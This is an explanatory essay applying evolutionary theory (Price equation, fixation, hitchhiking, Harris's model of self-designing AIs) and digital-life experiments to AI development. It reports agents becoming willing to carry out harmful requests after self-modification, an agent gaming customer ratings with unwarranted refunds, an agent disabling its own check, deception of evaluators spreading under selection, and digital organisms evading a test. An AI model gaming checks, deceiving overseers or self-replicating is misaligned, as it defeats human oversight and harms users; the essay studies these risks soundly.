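A breeder who selects for one trait can lose others without noticing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in agents that change themselves to improve at their work, and called the harmful cases "misevolution". Most of their experiments followed a single agent over time, without a population or competition between variants. These experiments are still relevant to evolution because copies of a changed agent would inherit the changes.

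In the clearest experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and saved the strategies it learned, while the model's weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the saved strategies. In another experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps a different agent followed to write code. The table gives the results of both experiments, including the effect of adding a short instruction either to treat memories only as references or to pay attention to safety.

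| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved sequence of steps, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. When the request was for malicious software, the combined answer could use code that actually contacted an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message pretending to. The search had rewarded good code, and more complete malicious code was more dangerous.

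Agents that trained on tasks they generated themselves also became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. One agent that operated a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites after this training. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Memory could make an agent's safety decline suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. In a related test, leading models were given a record of past successes. In more than 60% of cases, they took the action that had earned good ratings, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the record,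 none of them did so. But the researchers wrote these records by hand for 40 cases designed to create the conflict, so we cannot infer from the figure how often it would arise in normal use.

The results for tools are weaker evidence that change made the agents worse. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues offered agents popular software with malicious code hidden inside, even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, though an instruction to check for safety raised that to 69.0%. Neither test has a measurement from before the agents changed for comparison, and the low refusal rate seems mainly to reflect carelessness present from the start.

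### Blind variation, inherited learning and directed search

Agents that learn and then test their own modifications can change much faster than a population that depends on selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two speeds in a mathematical model that builds on earlier work by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo.

In each generation of the model, the environment is in one of two states, and each state rewards a different action. Individuals that choose the right action have offspring, and the others have none. The first action is right with probability p, and f is the share of a lineage's members that choose it. In the long run, a lineage does best when f = p. A lineage whose members all chose the action more likely to be right would grow quickly for a while, then die out the first time that action was wrong.

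Growth regret measures how much growth a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

R is zero when f = p and rises as f moves away from p. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

Lo and Zhao start with a population adapted to p = 0.4 and then change p to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves optimally for the new value. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours never change, so the population adapts only as this rare lineage outgrows the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the optimum and passes on the result. Under agent-directed evolution, the others first generate one or more variants, each closing a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant,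 which then learns as before.

In simulations, the Darwinian population took about 145 generations to cut growth regret to 1% of its starting value, and the Lamarckian population took 22. The agent-directed population took 6.2 generations when it tried one variant per generation and 3.9 when it tried ten. Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of about 8% per generation, that lineage takes roughly 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

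The ranking depends on the model's assumptions. In this model, inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap each time. The model also assumes that the Darwinian population has no mutations and that every variant an agent generates moves in the right direction. Real modifications often reduce performance, as the dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores show. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why directed search can be fast than for predicting how fast it will be.

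Its most important assumption is that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Suppose the evaluator instead rewards closeness to a mistaken target. In each generation, search and learning multiply the distance between behaviour and target by

(1 − λ)(1 − ρU)

where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes, ρ is the most that a single variant can close, and U, between 0 and 1, measures how well the best variant did. The formula is the same whether the target is right or wrong. With these numbers, a single variant and the learning that follows leave about 68% of the distance on average, and ten variants leave about 49%. More search therefore brings the lineage sooner to whatever the evaluator rewards.

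If the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.3, a lineage that starts at 0.4 moves steadily away from 0.6. Its measured performance improves while its true growth regret rises from 0.081 to 0.192. Lo and Zhao cite the agent that disabled its own check as a real example.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because reproduction still depends on the real environment, where the rare lineage at 0.6 grows fastest. Small mistakes take longest to correct because they give that lineage only a slight advantage. It would need about 50 generations to reach half the population with a target of 0.3, but about 450 with a target of 0.5.

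Breeding may lack even this slow correction. When developers use test scores to decide which agents reproduce, an agent that does what they want but scores lower will leave fewer descendants. The mistake can persist until someone examines the agents' behaviour independently and changes the test.

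## How selection and chance change a population

If developers copy the AI systems with the highest test scores, scores will usually rise. Whether people benefit depends on how a system's benefit to them relates to its score and on how the copies differ from the originals. George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two influences.

### The Price equation

For any trait with value z, the population's average changes from parents to offspring by

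Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here w is a parent's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number. The first term, which biologists call selection, is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The second term, E(wΔz), is transmission. It averages Δz, the difference between a parent and its average offspring, over all parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* explains that a population's average can change only if there is a change in how common each kind of individual is or in the trait's value in each kind.

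Suppose z is a model's benefit to people on a scale from 0 to 10. Three models score 2, 5 and 8, an average of 5. The first is cheap and entertaining and leaves six descendants, while the second leaves two and the third leaves one. If all nine descendants are exact copies, their average benefit is 30/9, or 3.3, so selection has lowered it by 1.7 points. If developers also improve every descendant by one point, the transmission term is +1 and the average still falls by 0.7. They would have to add more than 1.7 points in every such generation to raise the average.

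Selection therefore raises the average benefit only if more beneficial models tend to leave more descendants. Without that tendency, the benefit lasts only if descendants retain it, and grows only if someone improves them. Even with that tendency, careless changes to the descendants can cancel the gain.

Price also showed that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. If every available model flatters its users equally, the variance is zero, and users who dislike flattery cannot reduce it by choosing among models.

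The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true but predicts nothing by itself. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that this is essential information for a child learning the game. A developer could use the equation to work out why last year's models became less beneficial, but would need further assumptions to forecast how next year's will change.

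### How fast an advantage spreads

Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s offspring for every one that its rivals leave. The ratio of the variant to its rivals then grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. When the variant makes up 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 99% it is 99 to 1. The ratio has to grow 9,801-fold in between, which takes

ln(9,801)/ln(1 + s) = 9.19/ln(1 + s) generations

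An advantage of 5% (s = 0.05) takes 188 generations, and an advantage of 50% takes 23.

Converting generations into days or years is harder for AI than for animals. A generation is the average time from when a variant appears to when its offspring appear, and that depends on what people or programs are copying. The table uses illustrative intervals for base models (models trained from scratch) and fine-tuned versions. The interval for agents comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which completed 80 rounds in about two weeks.

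| What reproduces | Time per generation | From 1% to 99% at s = 0.05 | At s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 6 months | 94 years | 11 years |
| Fine-tuned versions | 1 week | 3.6 years | 5 months |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | 4 hours | 1 month | 4 days |

A generation in the Darwin Gödel Machine lasts at least one round. It may last dozens, because the archive keeps old agents and a parent may be dozens of rounds old when it produces a particular offspring.

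The formula starts when a variant already makes up 1% of the population. At s = 0.05, a variant takes about 95 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to 1%, and another 94 to reach half the population. Someone who checked only which variants were common would miss the first half of this rise. The calculation also assumes that s stays constant. If rivals can copy a variant's useful feature through merging or distillation, the feature may spread faster than the lineage in which it arose.

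### Chance and the number of parents

A new variant begins as a single copy, and even a good one can disappear before anyone builds on it. According to *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*, a variant's fate depends largely on chance while it is rare, and the kind of steady growth calculated above begins once it is common enough.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a new variant eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation. For a haploid population, in which each individual carries one copy of each gene, the probability is

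P = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. A variant that starts in one individual and has no effect on fitness has a 1/N probability of spreading to the whole population, because each of the N individuals at the start is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone. The haploid formula suits AI models better than the version for humans and most animals, because a copied model usually has one parent.

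| Effect on fitness | Chance of takeover, N = 1,000 | Chance of takeover, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| None | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 1% disadvantage | 1 in 24 billion | 4.1% |

In the population of 1,000, a 1% advantage makes a variant 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, although 98% of such variants still die out. In the population of 20, the same advantage raises the chance only from 5.0% to 6.0%. The harmful variant is nearly as likely to take over in the smaller population, whereas selection almost certainly removes it from the larger one. In general, selection has little influence on a variant whose advantage or disadvantage is much smaller than 1/N.

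The number of AI models in existence says little about N, because most of them may have no descendants. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations, counted only the individuals that produced offspring in each generation and treated that number as an upper limit on N. The true figure is lower when a few parents produce most of the offspring. If pᵢ is the share of the next generation that descends from parent i, then

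N = 1/Σpᵢ²

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen offspring have the same parent. Suppose a public collection holds 100,000 models, and half of the next generation descends from one popular model and 5% from each of ten others. The sum is 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275, so the effective population size is 1/0.275, or about 3.6.

Most new improvements in such a collection would be lost, because an improvement that arises in a randomly chosen model would probably be in one that nobody copies. When few individuals become parents, the chance that a slightly better variant takes over is roughly proportional to its advantage multiplied by the ratio of effective to actual population size, according to *The Effect of Post-Reproductive Lifespan on the Fixation Probability of Beneficial Mutations*.

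Kimura's formula assumes that parents differ only slightly in fitness, but developers may choose a few models as parents because they are much more capable than the rest. Selection for capability would then be strong despite the small number of parents. The formula is more useful for traits that developers do not examine. For example, the next generation may inherit a slight tendency to invent citations simply because the most capable model happened to have it.

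### Traits that spread with the winner

When people copy a model's weights, they copy all its traits together, so a harmful trait can spread because it is in the same model as a useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Cancer cells are a clear example because they also reproduce by copying. *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* points out that if a mutation spreads to every cell in a tumour, all the earlier mutations in its lineage must have spread too.

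*The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* models such a bundle by multiplying the effects of its parts. If a better coding method raises a variant's fitness by 10% and a tendency to waste memory lowers it by 3%, the combined fitness is 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067. This is a 6.7% advantage, so the wasteful tendency spreads along with the better coding method. A trait that harms people without affecting how often anyone copies the variant would not slow the bundle's spread.

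In animals, sexual reproduction limits hitchhiking by shuffling genes into new combinations, which can separate a good gene from a bad one near it. An agent's prompts and tools are easy to separate, since anyone can move a useful tool to another agent without the rest. A model's weights are harder to separate, because merging two models mixes the weights behind many abilities at once, including unwanted ones.

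Developers who want to keep only useful changes first have to identify them. In most systems that rewrite their own code, an agent makes each change after looking at one attempt at one task, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Its system instead compares results across tasks and lineages to isolate the effects of inherited changes. These comparisons help distinguish a useful change from one that was merely inherited with it, but only for effects that the tasks measure.

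### Correlated traits

Hitchhiking can begin with an accident, when two unrelated traits happen to occur in the same model. Traits can also be linked because they share a cause, and selection on one will then move the other again in every generation. Biologists call this a correlated response, and estimate its size as

CR = i × hₓ × h_y × r

The result is in standard deviations of the second trait. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in the first trait. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring inherit, and the formula uses the square root of each trait's heritability. The genetic correlation, r, measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

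Suppose developers build only on the most capable 10% of their models. If capability follows a bell curve, the chosen models exceed the average by 1.755 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.81 for both traits, hₓ and h_y are both 0.9. If capability has a genetic correlation of 0.3 with skill at misleading testers, then

CR = 1.755 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.43

Capability itself rises by 1.755 × 0.81 = 1.42 standard deviations. Misleading skill rises less, but if it also follows a bell curve with a constant spread, the share of models more than two standard deviations above the original average grows from 2.3% to 5.8% in one generation. If the correlation were −0.3, selection for capability would reduce misleading skill by the same amount. These figures only illustrate the calculation, and the correlation may change as selection continues.

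In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, some also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

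Reinforcement learning changes a single model, but the Price equation applies to any two collections whose members are linked. Soubki and colleagues treat a model's possible answers as the population. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a very small version of Qwen2.5 on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, but the model received a reward only for choosing the correct option. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained without suggestions, or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The Price equation accounted for the change closely,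 with an error of less than 0.033 in a measure based on the difference between two proportions.

A model that followed good suggestions got more answers right, so the habit of following suggestions directly helped it earn rewards. Soubki and colleagues call the habit a hitchhiker because the reward depended only on correctness, but it is less like a fox's floppy ears than that term implies.

Their second experiment is closer to the fox example. They followed 15 patterns of activity inside a larger model while it learned to solve mathematical word problems. Patterns that initially accompanied correct answers generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened within the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve after that. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction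 of change fairly well but its size poorly.

### AI systems that design their successors

The Price equation leads directly to a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the trait z is fitness itself and offspring exactly resemble their parents, the covariance becomes a variance, and average fitness rises by Var(f)/f̄ per generation, where f is each variant's fitness and f̄ is the average. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall under these assumptions. In a population split equally between variants with fitness 1 and 2, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.67 in one generation.

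The theorem fails if copying introduces enough change. A highly fit variant that most modifications would ruin can lose in the long run to a less fit one that tolerates them, an effect called survival of the flattest. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a formula for the case where fitness forms a bell-shaped peak and mutations are random. With two traits, a peak of height 2 whose width equals the typical size of a mutation gives a long-run growth factor of only 0.76 per generation. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide gives 1.09.

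Harris argues that random mutation is a bad model for AI systems that write their own successors, because they could change a great deal in one step and the changes would have a direction. He instead imagines an infinite tree of programs, in which each program proposes successors with certain probabilities and no line ever returns to an earlier program. People cannot choose what a program will propose, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

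A program's long-run success in this model depends on its lineage exponent. This is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, because it grows fourfold every two generations, just as it would with a constant fitness of 2.

Suppose one program has fitness 4, but all its descendants have fitness 1. A second program and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. If the two start in equal numbers, the first lineage quadruples in one generation and then stops growing. The second overtakes it in the fourth generation and makes up 94% of the population by the tenth. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5. Harris proves that a lineage whose exponent is reliably higher than that of everything else in the population eventually takes over, whatever the fitness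 of its first member.

There is some evidence of this difference between immediate and long-run success in real agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between how well coding agents score on benchmarks and how well they improve themselves. It judges agents by their descendants' scores, a method that resembles the lineage exponent but covers a limited number of descendants instead of an endless line.

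Average fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. If every program proposes exactly one successor, and that successor is always a little worse, fitness falls forever because there is no better variant to select. The model allows even capable programs to design worse successors. A temporary decline can also be a necessary step towards a better design, as it was for two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

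### What locked copies change

Harris then considers whether improvement would be guaranteed if every program had at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This condition prevents collapse, but if η is 0.1, it guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is at least a tenth of the best reachable fitness. Average fitness may still rise and fall indefinitely.

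A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies of itself. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness must approach the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. Unlocked programs lose at least 10% of their successors to locked lines, so they grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with fitness 1.9 loses none and grows by a factor of 1.9. It will eventually outgrow the unlocked programs, though it may need about 170 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the two combined. The same argument applies to locked lines with fitness closer to 2.

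Locked copies also take over the population, so most programs eventually stop producing new designs. The guarantee no longer holds if fitness has no upper limit. A new program could then be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors outnumber the locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless.

### Human benefit and deception in Harris's model

High fitness is good for people only if the fittest programs are also beneficial. Harris lets programs with the same fitness differ in their benefit, and writes μ(f) for the average benefit of programs with fitness f. If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit f*, and μ is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, then the theorem shows that the expected benefit approaches μ(f*). Whether this value is high or low depends on what people choose to reward.

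Rare disasters can make a population of programs harmful on average even when nearly all of them are beneficial. Suppose almost every program does one unit of good, but one in a million does a billion units of harm. The average benefit is then about −999 units per program. If the possible harm has no limit, the expected benefit can fall without bound while the population's fitness approaches its maximum.

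Harris models deception by making fitness the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from misleading the people who decide which programs get computing power. Programs inherit the two parts independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable values, because the sum cannot reach its maximum unless both do.

If capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3, a fully capable honest program has fitness 10 and a fully capable deceptive one has 13. The deceptive program's 30% advantage would take it from 1% to 99% of a population of fully capable honest programs in about 35 generations. Deception can spread this way if evaluators reward it at all, even if they reward capability more.

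### Testing the assumptions

The deception result depends heavily on the assumption that a program can have the maximum of both traits. If every attempt to mislead evaluators risked discovery, and a program lost more computing power when discovered than it gained by deception, the fittest program would be honest. A trade-off could have a similar effect, for example if a program had to give up useful work to maintain its deception. But a more capable program may also be better at deceiving people. The two traits would then tend to rise together, contrary to Harris's assumption that they evolve independently.

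Harris tentatively suggests that automatic, objective tests could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators. Programs might still exploit faults in the tests, however, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did by disabling its check.

The assumption of locked copies is technically plausible, because exact copying is easy and developers can keep old versions. A constant fitness for those copies is less plausible. People may give less computing power to an old coding agent once better ones appear, even though its code has not changed. In Harris's model, fitness depends only on the program itself, so the model leaves out changing demand, competition from better systems, communication between AI systems, and their responses to what people do.

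The tree excludes merging and the reuse of code from other lineages, as Harris acknowledges. In real AI development, a lineage that is dying out can pass a useful tool or a harmful behavior to a successful one. The dying lineage's exponent would then poorly predict what happens to its traits.

Harris also leaves out chance, calculating each program's share of the population exactly, as if the population were infinitely large. A better lineage can therefore start from a tiny share and still win. In a finite population, the first locked copy of an excellent program might by chance never run again. Harris's theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time, but developers may change their tests or abandon a whole family of models after a few generations.

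## What evolved in digital worlds where no one set the goal

Harris's programs exist only in a mathematical model, but since about 1990 researchers have run real populations of self-copying programs in digital worlds where nobody chooses which programs reproduce. A program leaves descendants there if it gets copied before it loses its place in memory. These worlds are small working examples of the ecosystem scenario.

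### Tierra

The best-known early example is Tom Ray's Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, in which Ray placed one hand-written program, an 80-instruction ancestor. The ancestor found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own simulated processor and did the same. No program could write over another's memory, but any program could read and run its neighbours' code.

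Tierra introduced errors in three ways. It flipped a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions the programs executed. It also flipped a bit once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring carried a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally gave a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back, and a program generally moved forward when it made an error. The reaper therefore tended to delete old and faulty programs first.

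Nothing in Tierra rewarded a particular behaviour, but its rules still favoured some programs. When every program got equally long turns on the processor, short programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Ray could remove this advantage by giving longer programs longer turns. Parasites flourished in the runs that favoured short programs.

A single flipped bit produced the first parasite. The ancestor marked the start of its copying code and its own end with patterns that differed by one bit. When a mutation turned the first pattern into the second, the mutant calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without copying code. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but their processors could find and run a neighbour's copying code. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and other types followed.

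| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own code, and the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Could live off the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Ran its own code and took over the processors of parasites |
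| Social program | 61 | Needed a similar program next to it in memory |
| Cheat | 27 | Sat between two social programs and took over the processor that passed between them |

When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor made hyper-parasites from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left memory full of closely related programs. Social programs then spread, because relying on similar neighbours allowed them to be shorter. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray puts the whole sequence at about a billion executed instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers he used.

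Parasites also affected how many types of host survived. In one trial without mutation, eight of 20 types remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray added a parasite to the same community, 15 types of host remained after 35 million.

Some programs became much more efficient. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the shortest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. After a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use to spend less time checking whether a loop has finished.

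In runs that did not favour short programs, program lengths stayed near 80 instructions while between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions were executed. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 and did not settle at much greater lengths. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's copying error rate, a program of 1,000 instructions would have averaged 0.4 to 1 new errors per copy, so these communities had probably crossed the error threshold.

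### The organisms that passed a test by stopping

Programs in Avida, a later digital world, also descend from a hand-written ancestor, but those that perform certain calculations receive more processor time as a reward (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Life*). This lets them reproduce faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria had to stop such organisms from evolving faster reproduction so that he could study how they cope with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

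Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved code that stopped copying when it received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce, so they survived the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose because some organisms performed the rewarded calculations only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and it still gained speed afterwards. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so if one passed by chance, its exact copies were not tested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the main population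 and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

These programs could not represent a test or an experimenter. The deception evolved because the screen deleted all fast mutants except those that looked slow. The same could happen in any population whose members have heritable differences in how they respond to a test, so later proposals for AI include tests that variants cannot recognise.

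### Replicators from random code

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a hand-written ancestor. They started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two randomly chosen programs end to end, ran them as one for a limited number of steps and separated them again. While running, the joined code could change or copy any of its own bytes, so either program could overwrite the other. Nothing scored the programs, and their number never changed.

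Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the whole population could be compressed, since many copies of one program take little space to describe.

Three controls tested where these programs came from. A takeover occurred 3 times in 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs, so the random starting code rarely contained a program that could spread that quickly. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Without random mutation, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the long runs still ended in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

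Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised this conclusion in a follow-up that shares two authors with the first paper. Working in *BFF*, they used a detector that checks individual programs, so they could distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. Interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Random generation took 29 million programs when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, but it is necessary for a takeover because a program can only overwrite programs it meets.

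Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either, although replicators planted in either version often took over.

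### Language models that rebuild themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether a language model could evolve in a similar way. The genome in these experiments is the text of a computer program. When run, the program builds a small language model and trains it on that same text. Given the prompt "Let there be life!", the trained model then writes out the genome one character at a time. Running this new text produces the next model.

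The model generates each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes gets one wrong. These mistakes are the mutations, and a model that has memorised its genome better makes fewer of them.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others failed to reproduce, because almost any change broke the program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores when running the code, mutations in them passed from parent to offspring.

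To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started again with an ancestor that was deliberately poor at copying itself. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that set the model's size and how it was trained, and a mutation in one of these lines could change the model without breaking the program.

The population held 100 organisms, and each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion to train its own model, and each offspring took another trillion, so the ancestor could produce 24. The computer filled the next generation by drawing 100 offspring at random, without scoring them.

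After 16 generations, 92% of the average organism's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for most of this, one that made the model larger and one that made it learn faster. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. The population nearly died out before these mutations spread, when only 7 to 12 organisms could reproduce in each of generations 1 to 3.

In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little computation they needed to train. One mutant hardly trained its model at all, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Low computation was a poor measure of fitness because it did not reflect whether the offspring worked.

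Hintze then followed three single lineages, each with different extra content in its genome. These experiments were closer to breeding, because a formula determined which offspring continued the line. In two experiments, the formula rewarded accurate and efficient copying. In the third, it rewarded only the score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones.

| Trait | Did selection favour it? | Result |
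|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy, first lineage | Yes | Fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion |
| A short story in the same genome | No | Shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and lost words |
| Cost and accuracy of copying, second lineage | Yes | No beneficial mutation appeared |
| 100 facts in the same genome | No | 26 mutated, and the model answered 84 of 100 questions correctly |
| Skill at the game, third lineage | Yes | Rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps |

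The game-playing rules improved quickly because this genome contained a mechanism that changed them much more than it changed the rest of the text. A program that mutated the rules directly, without a language model, did about as well. The resources needed to make a copy doubled because nothing selected against the increase.

The results were worse when the weights were the genome. In that version, each organism copied its weights with small random changes and skipped training. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average score in the same game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 others evolved code that skipped the mutation step, so their copies became exact and evolution stopped.

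Hintze also tried to reproduce a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it teach a new model of the same design. The new model learned to copy the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making this copy would take about two days on a data-centre GPU. A population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

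### What limits the comparison with AI

Parasitism and deception do not require intelligence, since both evolved in programs that understood nothing. An AI system's lack of intent to exploit or deceive anyone therefore does not prevent it from doing either. We cannot tell from these experiments how often this would happen among AI systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects cases because they surprised researchers, and it does not count the experiments in which nothing surprising happened.

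All these worlds made replication easy. Tierra and Avida began with a working replicator, and the language of the random programs had an instruction for copying a byte. Hintze's models relied on software that ran every genome they wrote. An AI system on the internet would have to find computing power and keep access to it. But the first replicator would not have to arise by chance, because people or other AI systems could write one. Hintze gave nine leading models a description of the environment, and five wrote a genome that worked for at least two generations.

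The programs were also tiny. One flipped bit could turn an 80-instruction program into a parasite, partly because Ray had designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutations. Ordinary machine code breaks far more easily when mutated, but this would hinder AI agents less because they can rewrite code deliberately. Evolution among AI agents could therefore be slower or faster than it was in Tierra.

The worlds were also closed. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls the simulated environments of evolutionary robotics "nearly always closed-world and spartan". Tierra's programs likewise had only memory, processor time and each other to exploit. Agents on public networks have far more to exploit, but administrators can delete them. Ray kept Tierra on a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

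Mistakes also do little harm in a closed world. Lehman notes that experimenters usually fix a badly designed measure of fitness by trial and error, which takes little more than time and effort in a simulation. Ofria's first repair failed, but his organisms could do no damage while he worked on the second.

Evolution in these worlds often stalled. Tierra's programs stopped growing longer, and the populations that copied their own weights barely improved at their game. This is evidence against self-copying programs gaining abilities indefinitely. It is less reassuring about parasites, because they typically appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions of runs that could last for billions.

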